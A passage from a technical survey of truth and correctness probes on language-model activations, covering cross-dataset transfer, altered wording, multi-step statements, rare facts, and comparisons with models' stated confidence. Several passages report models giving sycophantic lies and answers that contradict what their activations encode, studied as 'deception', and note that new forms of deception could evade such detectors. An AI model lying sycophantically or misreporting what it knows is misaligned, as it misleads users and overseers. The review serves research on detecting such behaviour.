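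| Statement | Activation | City probe | Chemistry probe | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, true | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| City, false | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Chemistry, true | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemistry, false | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The joint probe is always right, but it only adds together two unrelated detectors and would fail on a third subject with its own direction. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that adding up seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven sets.

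Transfer between subjects is better evidence of a shared feature, because in this example it would fail completely. The five types of statement show this transfer, but sycophantic lies mostly don't. Ying and colleagues also looked for shared directions by repeatedly training a probe on all the datasets and deleting its direction from the activations. The first five directions worked well on every dataset. After they deleted the shared directions, others remained that worked on one dataset and were close to chance on the rest.

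The model may not use the general direction. When Ying and colleagues shifted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's activations along most of the specific directions, its preference for correct answers over wrong ones rose slightly, but it fell slightly when they used the general direction. They suggest that the general direction could be a sum of specific ones, which would make it useful for detecting falsehoods but not for changing the model's behaviour.

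Ying and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Azizian and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every dataset they tested it on. Azizian and colleagues also got nearly full performance when they trained on all seven datasets, but poor performance when they left out the one used for testing. Applying a probe to a subject missing from its training data is like testing it on the omitted dataset. Ying and colleagues also warn that new kinds of deception could escape even a broadly trained detector.

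Transfer can also depend on post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the statement types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In Qwen models, though, the probe directions moved apart only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the size of the effect depends partly on how they fit the probe.

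### Retraining on altered wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, researchers kept the facts the same, changed the wording and trained new probes on each altered version. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Their statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's True-False set and from three question sets, TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU (exam questions on 57 topics). They turned each question into a test item by adding one of its possible answers.

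| Alteration | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Typos | Inserted, deleted or replaced one to five characters |
| Punctuation noise | Added a stray symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| Word order | Rearranged clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* |
| Translation | Machine-translated the text into French or Spanish |
| Negation | Negated the statement and reversed its label |

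They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model finds the text hard to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigned to each token given the earlier ones. If a three-token text has probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If a typo lowers the middle probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 25.

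Perplexity is an indirect measure of how much a text resembles a model's training data. To check it, the researchers counted how often each six-token sequence in the True-False statements appeared in the public training data of OLMo 7B Instruct. Versions with higher counts tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69, so perplexity is a reasonable but rough guide to familiarity.

### How much separation the models lost

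The researchers fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the linear probe, the non-linear probe and P(True) all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The paper's appendix swaps the two probes' slopes, but they differ by less than their standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08.

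These slopes are hard to convert into a loss of accuracy. The paper calls them standardised, but the steepest is −5.30, and a standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't go below −1. If the slopes depend on the scale of perplexity, comparing them across models is also risky, because each model produces its own perplexities. The table gives the appendix's figures for the True-False set.

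| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The researchers conclude from the last row that larger models may have more brittle representations. But P(True) fell much more slowly than either probe on the 70-billion-parameter model. If P(True) also started high, the model could still correctly judge many of the altered statements that the probes got wrong.

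Another possible explanation is the choice of layers. The researchers tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover the second half of a 32-layer model well, but Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers. Wu and Wei found that the best layer was always 64–80% of the way through a model. In Llama 3.1 70B, that would be roughly layers 51 to 64, none of which the researchers tried.

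The flat Gemma slopes may be misleading too. The linear probe's slope on the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, as we would expect if Gemma's perplexities covered an enormous range. A low starting AUROC can also make a slope look flat, so the researchers left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes. Its AUROC was only 0.59 before they altered anything.

### Two slopes for the same exam questions

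The paper gives two slopes for the non-linear probe on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, −1.76 and −0.53. The steeper slope comes from a subset of 11 topics, which the researchers used to save computing time, and the shallower one from a later analysis of all 57. The subset includes three high-school history topics that are among the four with the steepest slopes. Averaging the topic slopes in the appendix gives −1.06 for the subset and −0.79 for the full set, so the choice of topics probably explains only part of the difference.

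The later analysis also tested whether performance dropped only on questions that the model couldn't answer. On questions that the model answered correctly in the ordinary exam format, the probe's AUROC was higher, but its slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for the full set. For P(True), the slope was −0.67 on these questions and −0.59 on the full set. Altered wording evidently reduced performance even when the model could answer the original question. An AUROC that starts higher has further to fall, so the slightly steeper slopes don't mean that performance on these questions is more sensitive to wording.

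Surprisingly, topics with low perplexity often had steep slopes. The researchers infer that more training text on a topic may do little to make a model's knowledge of it more robust. The scale of perplexity could also produce this pattern. Suppose an alteration doubles perplexity and lowers AUROC by 0.1 on two topics. If one topic starts at a perplexity of 5 and the other at 20, the first slope is four times as steep, although AUROC falls by the same amount. The history questions also include passages averaging over 200 words or tokens, so their slopes may reflect length as much as subject.

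On the True-False set, translating statements left perplexity roughly unchanged but reduced the probes' AUROC more than the trend for other alterations would predict, so perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes a statement difficult for a probe. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the retrained probes' AUROC, though it reduced P(True)'s AUROC.

### What retraining leaves open

Each altered version had its own probe, so the losses can't come from a direction or threshold that suited only the original wording. The paper attributes them to brittle representations inside the models, but several other causes are possible.

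Some alterations may have changed or destroyed a statement's meaning. One wrong character can turn "Iran" into "Iraq", and a symbol after every fifth character could make a rare name unrecognisable. If the alterations reversed the truth of 5% of the statements but the labels stayed the same, even a perfect reader would have an AUROC of 0.95. The researchers acknowledge that punctuation noise is unrealistic and that natural paraphrases with the same meaning are hard to generate automatically. Asking people to judge a sample of the altered statements would show how much of the meaning survived.

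Mistranslation could have the same effect. The researchers used a machine translation system, NLLB-200, which could produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. These would have low perplexity but the wrong label, which might account for some of the harm from translation. The models may also be worse at judging facts in French and Spanish. Testing statements translated by people would help to separate the two explanations.

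The probes may also have missed information elsewhere in the model. A three-layer neural network lost about as much as the linear probe on the smaller models, so a simple curved boundary wouldn't have solved the problem. But both kinds of probe read only the final token at one layer, which the researchers chose for its performance on the original statements. A model might need more layers to process a garbled sentence, or the relevant information might be at an earlier token. The slow decline of P(True) on the largest Llama model makes it a serious possibility that the probes missed such information.

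Finally, some of the loss may be noise that averaging would remove. Researchers could check this by averaging the scores of, say, ten differently garbled copies of each statement, as they would with rewordings.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as borderline

A margin in Williamson's sense depends on how close a statement is to the boundary between true and false, so even a loss on unfamiliar statements that survived all these checks wouldn't be one. Adding a typo to "The city of Paris is in France" makes it less familiar but no closer to being false. The claim that a 1,001-kilometre river is longer than 1,000 kilometres is very close to the boundary, however ordinary its wording.

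In the noise model, where accuracy is Φ(|d|/σ), unfamiliar wording would leave the distance d unchanged and increase the noise σ. It could also weaken the signal, which has the same effect on accuracy. The table shows how accuracy changes if σ doubles.

| Distance d | Familiar wording (σ = 1) | Unfamiliar wording (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 55% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98% |

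Unfamiliar wording widens the unreliable zone, so a statement at d = 2 becomes as hard to classify as one at d = 1 was with familiar wording. The largest losses in the table are at intermediate distances, because statements very close to the boundary were already hard to classify and noise rarely pushes distant ones across it. A probe could therefore lose a lot of accuracy on an altered dataset that contains no borderline statements.

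To measure both effects, researchers could write claims comparing rivers' lengths with 1,000 kilometres, choose rivers that differ from that length by several known amounts, and garble each claim to several degrees. The slopes in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* can't be used to measure both effects, because its datasets don't record how far each statement is from the line between true and false.

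## Harder statements and weaker knowledge

A statement in ordinary words can still be hard to judge. It may take several steps to work out, like "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." It may depend on a rare fact, such as who won an acting award in 1968. Or it may be only slightly wrong, like "37 + 15 = 53".

A statement that is only slightly wrong is close to the line between true and false, so its distance d in the noise model is smaller. Extra steps and rare facts instead increase the noise σ or weaken the signal. A drop in accuracy on hard statements is therefore evidence of a margin only if researchers have measured closeness separately.

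### More steps to work out

Poulis and colleagues wrote nine sets of statements that take more and more operations to check. The sets about cities all use the same basic facts about where cities are, so the harder sets don't need rarer knowledge.

| What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall one fact | Paris is in France |
| Recall one fact and apply "not" | Paris is not in Australia |
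| Recall two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| Count for two countries over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston |
| One, two or three arithmetic operations | 37 + 15 = 52; (37 + 15) − 4 = 48; (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

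In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained and tested on the same set were almost perfect on the first four sets. AUROC dropped to about 0.8 for lists of three cities, and lists of four or five were barely harder. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can judge a two-city list by checking each city against the country, and needs to keep a count only for lists of three or more. True and false statements also separated in later layers for counting and arithmetic than for simple facts.

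On five-city lists, the probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57, and retraining raised it to 0.82. As with negation, the part of the failure that retraining fixed came from the probe's direction.

The shortfall from 0.82 to 1 is large and harder to explain. A probe would score 0.82 if it guessed on 60% of the statements and ranked the rest perfectly. Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to do the task can't explain the transfer failure, because the retrained probe can detect the truth. That is a good argument about the gap between the two probes, but it doesn't cover the statements that the retrained probe also gets wrong. The model may miscount many of the lists, which they could not rule out because they did not look at its own answers.

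The probe could also be too simple. Suppose one direction in the activations represents the stated count minus the real one. True statements would be at zero, and false ones might be at +2 if the stated count is too high or −2 if it is too low. A linear probe along that direction would have an AUROC of 0.5, because the true statements lie between two groups of false ones. A probe that squared the difference would make no mistakes. Poulis and colleagues used linear probes at the final token only, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't rule out a non-linear signal or one spread across other tokens. Their probes also had 1,400 training statements for the five-city lists and 700 for each arithmetic set, which may be too few.

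They also caution that harder statements are longer and that the four models they tested have only 2 to 9 billion parameters. Length probably isn't the main reason the lists are hard, because a list of five cities is longer than a list of three but hardly any harder. Model size is a more serious concern. The same difficulty boundary appeared in all four models, but Wu and Wei found that probe error kept falling as models grew to 72 billion parameters.

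Arithmetic shows a different pattern. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three, and retraining may not help much. When the model was asked whether the equation was correct, a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on new ones. With the same prompt, the probe trained on two operations averaged 0.96 on the three simplest city sets. It had found a direction that works well for easy facts, so the direction doesn't seem to be the problem. For longer calculations, the signal at that token seems to be weak for any linear probe, perhaps because the model hasn't worked out the answer.

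### How close a wrong answer is

The false equations in these sets are all off by 1 to 10. Poulis and colleagues report how well the probes did on each set as a whole, but not how accuracy varied with the size of the error. That breakdown would test directly for a margin, because the size of the error measures distance from the truth independently of the probe, and researchers can vary it without changing the wording or the number of steps.

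A hypothetical example shows why the average isn't enough. Suppose one method uses the activations to estimate the result of each equation, with a normally distributed error (standard deviation 3), and accepts the equation if its claimed result is within 4 of the estimate. Another method recovers the exact result 46% of the time and otherwise guesses, accepting two equations in three. Both methods accept 82% of true equations.

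| Error in the claimed result | Rejected by the rough estimator | Rejected by the occasional guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 64% |
| 2 | 28% | 64% |
| 5 | 63% | 64% |
| 10 | 98% | 64% |

If errors from 1 to 10 are equally common, both readers reject 64% of false equations overall. But only the rough estimator has a margin, because the guesser is just as likely to miss an error of 10 as an error of 1.

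A third pattern is possible if a model checks the last digit. The product 74 × 68 is 5,032, so a model that relied on this check would catch a claimed result of 5,037 but miss 5,042, which has the right last digit despite the larger error. Researchers should also measure the error as a percentage of the correct result. An error of 5 is about 10% of 52 but only 0.1% of 5,032, so a model that only estimates the result would find the second much harder to notice. The same analysis would work for the city lists, where a false count can be off by one or by several.

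*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) measured how error size affected the answers of a model called Jev, not the output of a probe. In a true/false format, Jev rejected only 16% of results that were off by 1 to 5, but 84% of those off by 195 to 200. This looks like a margin, with larger errors easier to reject. In another format, which the paper calls Boolean, the rejection rate instead fell from 100% for the smallest errors to 84% for the largest.

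If Jev had only a rough idea of the right result, small errors should have been harder to reject in both formats. In a related test, Jev chose the right result at least 99% of the time when it was an option, but usually failed to reject the alternatives when it wasn't. So the poor rejection of near misses probably comes more from how Jev handles the question than from what it can calculate. However, rejection rates alone can be misleading, because a model that answered "false" to everything would reject 100% of wrong results.

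Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) ran the closest experiment with probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. They used five types of error, including adding 1 and multiplying by 10. In every model, a linear probe distinguished correct from corrupted versions with an AUROC above 0.98.

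That average limits how badly the probes could have done on the smallest errors, which were off by one. Each of the five error types made up about a fifth of the errors, and the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the five types. Even if the other four types scored a perfect 1.0, off-by-one errors must have scored at least 0.90 for the overall AUROC to reach 0.98. In the best model, where the overall AUROC was 0.997, they must have scored at least 0.985, which leaves little room for a gap between them and the other types.

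However, the probes may have relied partly on how the numbers looked. If the correct results were often round numbers, for example, adding 1 would produce numbers that weren't round. Much of the signal was already present after the first layer, which is very early for a model to have checked a calculation. Poulis and colleagues found that arithmetic truth emerged in much later layers. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits and length can correlate with the label, but their probes still detected errors in new problems and errors of types missing from the training data. This makes it less likely that the probes relied on a cue specific to one type of error.

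### Rare facts and the wording of the question

Researchers have mostly used correctness probes to study rare facts. These probes may learn only which questions are hard for everybody, as Kadavath and colleagues cautioned. Suppose a model answers 90% of 50 easy questions correctly and 30% of 50 hard ones. A classifier that predicts "right" for every easy question and "wrong" for every hard one has an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.81, but it can't distinguish the hard questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

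*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested for this shortcut with 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly and 33% of the obscure ones. Kazei trained a correctness probe on the activation at the end of the prompt, then compared it with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty.

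| Questions | Always predicting the commoner outcome | Best classifier using question features | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Facts from before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |

The probe looked useful compared with always predicting the more common outcome. But it beat predictions based on the question features by at most 3 points, and did slightly worse than them on obscure facts. These differences are within the variation between test samples, which was 3 to 6 points.

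The result doesn't hold for every model. On two larger collections of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the question features by 25 and 21 points. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4 and 10 points. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin on PopQA was only 6 points. Kazei suggests that Llama's post-training may be responsible, because it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. Most of Llama's margin remained without the refusals, so the probe wasn't only detecting upcoming refusals.

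Even a 25-point gain doesn't prove that a probe has detected something about its own model, because the question features are crude and activations may show more accurately how obscure a name is. Other models' results on the same questions are a better measure of difficulty.

### Difficulty that other models share

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Knowing Without Naming*. They asked six Qwen and Llama models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to name 2,406 English and Chinese words from their definitions. A model failed on a word if none of its 21 attempts was acceptable. The table gives the AUROC of several ways of predicting failure, across four of the models in both languages.

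| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word frequency, length and similar features | 0.60–0.61 in English, 0.73–0.75 in Chinese |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.58–0.72 |
| P(True) for the model's answer | 0.72–0.84 |
| Failures of the other five models on the same word | 0.86–0.93 |

The other models' failures predicted a model's failure much better than a probe on its own activations did. In Chinese, even the simple features did better than the probe. Xia and colleagues conclude that the probe mostly detects how hard a word is for every model. They consider it useful for predicting errors, but not evidence of self-knowledge.

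Their comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't settle it. Models largely share the same failures, yet a probe could still contain some information specific to its model. The other models' failures also come from more than a hundred attempts at each word, while the probe uses a single activation from before the model has produced anything. A more direct test would check whether the probe still helps predict a model's failures after accounting for the other models' failures.

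A model may still have knowledge of a word it fails to name. Given the correct first letter, the models produced 62% of the English words they had failed to name, compared with 11% when they tried again without the hint. A truth probe might therefore do well on a statement linking such a word to its definition, even if a correctness probe correctly predicts that the model can't name it.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations hold information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack. They trained some probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its own activations, and others to predict this from the activations of a different model reading the same question. Across whole test sets, the model's own activations usually gave little or no advantage. The models being compared were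 either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so one model's activations predicted another's success well.

They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes reading a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on facts, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons, but no consistent advantage on mathematics. The factual result is good evidence that some of the signal is specific to the individual model, but 5% may overstate how much. The two models' results are always opposite on these questions, so a probe that reads the other model's activations scores lower if it picks up whether that model succeeded.

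Difficulty is also easy to read from several models' activations. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, trained probes on four models to predict how much text a single reference model would generate while solving a competition problem. The four probes ranked problems very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.926. Some of that agreement is expected, because all four learned from the same reference model's labels. Still, the result shows that a probe on one model can predict how much text another model will generate to solve a problem.

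### Holding difficulty fixed

The best way to rule out difficulty as an explanation is to compare two answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model answered each of 1,164 logic questions several times, and a probe read the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before the model stated an answer.

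Across different questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683, and a baseline that combined features of the question with the model's confidence in the tokens it produced had an AUROC of 0.681. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe must therefore have detected something besides the question's difficulty.

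A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens chose the right answer 75% of the time, so the probe's result doesn't show that it had privileged access to the model's state. The probe did well mainly where the wrong answer reached a conclusion first, so both the probe and the classifier may have detected signs of haste in the text. The result is also based on only 73 pairs, and the probe did no better than chance on school mathematics problems.

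If a truth probe's training data contain a true and a false statement about every fact, the probe can't use difficulty as a shortcut the way a correctness probe can, because a fact's rarity doesn't help distinguish the true statement from the false one. Rarity can still reduce the probe's accuracy, because the model may never have learned the fact. If a probe is 95% accurate on capital cities and 65% accurate on villages, the most likely explanation is that the model learned less about villages, as other models probably did too.

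Researchers could check this by training truth probes on several models and comparing which statements the probes misclassify. Errors shared across models would suggest facts that are rare in all the models' training data. Errors specific to one model would be more informative, but they could still come from a gap in that model's knowledge. Before attributing errors to the probe's access to the model's state, researchers would have to find statements that the model can judge correctly but the probe can't. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* took a step toward this by testing its probes separately on exam questions that the model had answered correctly.

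## Whether probes and verbal reports fail on the same items

Researchers have to compare a probe with the model's verbal reports item by item to find statements that the model can judge but the probe can't, because average scores don't show which items each gets wrong. In the invented example below, the probe and the verbal report each score a right answer above a wrong one in three of the four possible pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75.

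| Answer | Probe | Report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Right, second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, first | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Wrong, second | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The probe scores the first wrong answer too high and the verbal report scores the second too high, so averaging their scores puts every right answer above every wrong one. Averaging wouldn't have helped if both had scored the same wrong answer too high.

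### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires the probe and the report to predict the same thing. The probes of Goel and colleagues detected errors planted in arithmetic problems almost perfectly, but they were close to chance at predicting whether an error would make the model's final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't predict this either, because it took only two values, and their error rates were indistinguishable. Comparing the probes' success at detecting planted errors with the reports' failure to predict wrong answers would make the probes look far better, although neither could predict wrong answers. The comparison also depends on when each measurement is taken. P(True) beat the probe of Xia and colleagues, but it was computed from the model's finished answer, while the probe read only the question.

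A probe also learns from labelled examples, while a report usually comes from a prompt without any training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much this can matter for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.554, while a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions scored 0.805. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence that matched how often it had answered each of those 2,000 questions correctly in ten attempts. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.774, which closed most of the gap, but this result was exploratory and came after the planned version failed. The training also cut the model's accuracy from 57% to 50%, so the AUROCs before and after training are based on different sets of right answers.

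The last requirement is a baseline that uses only the question. Kazei found that such baselines predicted one small model's correctness almost as well as a probe. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations improve predictions based on a model's output. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. In a second task, where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base, activations added less than 0.005. Knowing which identifier was involved already gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement.

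### Three kinds of disagreement

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined individual disagreements between probes and model answers. They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets: BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims). They also tried a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities.

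| Questions | Model | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu, Casper and colleagues sorted the disagreements between probes and models' answers into three kinds. In "confabulation", the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model are each more accurate on a different subset of questions. In "deception", both are confident and the probe is right, though the researchers don't infer any intention to deceive. In most disagreements, the probe or the model was unsure. Disagreements in which both were confident were common only on CREAK, where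 the probes also made many errors of their own.

The gains from averaging are evidence that the two sometimes failed on different questions, especially on SciQ. The probes' higher accuracy is harder to interpret because they were trained on labels. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on labelled questions and answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

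### A misplaced threshold in the answers

The models' accuracy on CREAK was close to 50%, which is what a model would get by answering "true" to everything. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes an extreme case of this. When asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, though only half of them did. A linear probe tested on logical structures missing from its training data had an AUROC of 0.964.

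The probe and the model's answers seem to fail on very different items. All the model's errors were on the 600 invalid conclusions, while the probe misclassified about 122 of the 1,200. So the probe also misclassified at most about a fifth of the items the model got wrong.

But most of the difference came from the threshold between answering "YES" and "NO". Before a model outputs a word, it computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token. The gap between the "YES" and "NO" logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.887, but all the gaps were on the "YES" side of the threshold, 4.6 standard deviations from it on average. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt raised it to 82%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the logit gap's.

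Comparing which items a probe and a verbal report get wrong therefore requires a fitted threshold for each. Without fitted thresholds, a model that always answers "YES" shares few errors with any good probe, no matter how similarly the two rank the statements. The same problem could explain much of the CREAK result. Liu, Casper and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought that better prompts would probably have changed the disagreements, particularly on CREAK.

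### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured only ranking in *Inside-Out*, so a misplaced threshold can't explain their results. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and added the right answer if it was missing. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which a scoring method ranks the right one higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations ranks answers better than any score computed from its output.

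One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B was far more likely to output "BMW" than any other answer. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". It ranked five of the eight right–wrong pairs correctly, while a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of P(True), which was always the best output score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

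All the answers compared were to the same question, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting which questions were hard. But it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and P(True) had no training, so some of the gap may come from those labels, as it did for Gemma 3 4B.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers read the output. P(True) always ranked answers better than the probability of the answer's text did, so a probe compared only with that probability would have shown a larger advantage. Armstrong and colleagues compared their correctness direction only with the text's probability, adjusted for length. The direction chose the right answer more often, by up to 32 points on factual questions and by 38–52 points on TruthfulQA, but some of that advantage may come from the weak baseline.

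TruthfulQA, which contains popular misconceptions, also stood out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). For each model and dataset, the paper selected the half of the items on which the model's yes/no answer was most confident. Models were wrong on 39% of these items in TruthfulQA, and a probe beat the model's own confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30 in AUROC, depending on how the probe was fitted. Probes added little on datasets where 74–83% of the confident answers were right.

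So probes can catch some confident errors, most clearly popular misconceptions. A baseline that uses only the text of TruthfulQA's answers would help show whether the probes are detecting falsehood in those answers or the typical features of misconceptions.

### An audit of five models

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems. They compared the model's stated confidence, a linear probe applied at the end of the question, and the agreement among ten sampled answers.

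Their main result concerns resolution, which measures how well a signal separates answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. Suppose a signal sorts N answers into groups by confidence. If group k has nₖ answers, of which a share yₖ are right, and the share right overall is y, then

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(yₖ − y)²

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, including 35 of the first 50 and 5 of the other 50. The table compares three signals. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

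| Signal | First 50 | Other 50 | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Calibrated | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The overconfident signal is badly calibrated, but it separates the two groups as well as the calibrated signal. It also has a better Brier score than the constant signal, which is no help in choosing which answers to trust.

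Ghosh and colleagues had all three of their signals for 842 questions.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so a perfect signal would have had a resolution of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Stated confidence achieved about 16% of that, the probe 25% and agreement among samples 31%, though agreement takes about ten times as much computation.

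Even these figures may overstate the resolution of stated confidence. The questions came from ten combinations of model and question set, and Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the signals separately for each combination. A signal that was constant within every combination would therefore still gain some resolution from differences in accuracy between combinations. If a model got 10% of one set right and 50% of another set of the same size, such a signal would have a resolution of 0.04, which is more than stated confidence achieved.

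The correlation between stated confidence and the probe shows the same effect. It rose from 0.086 for the raw values to 0.83 after calibration, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between combinations. The low raw correlation suggests that the two signals mostly flagged different questions. However, the probe learned to predict whether the ten samples would disagree, not whether the answer was right, so a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way would count as consistent.

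Stated confidence also depended heavily on how Ghosh and colleagues asked for it. They used a number from 0 to 100, five verbal labels such as "fairly confident", and a choice between answering and passing in which wrong answers lost points. The correlations between the formats were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247, all below the required minimum of 0.60. The model gave a number of 90 or higher in 87% of cases, but still passed on 27% of those questions. A study that used a different format could therefore find that reports fail on different items, even with the same model and questions.

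Ghosh and colleagues weakened the case for the early-layer probes by comparing them with a classifier that read only the words in the question. At the first layer where a probe worked, it did no better than the classifier in 9 of 11 factual-recall combinations. At its best layer, the probe beat the classifier in all 11, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. These margins are probably too high, because they use the highest score from 21 depths on at most about 100 questions.

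### Confidence in forecasts

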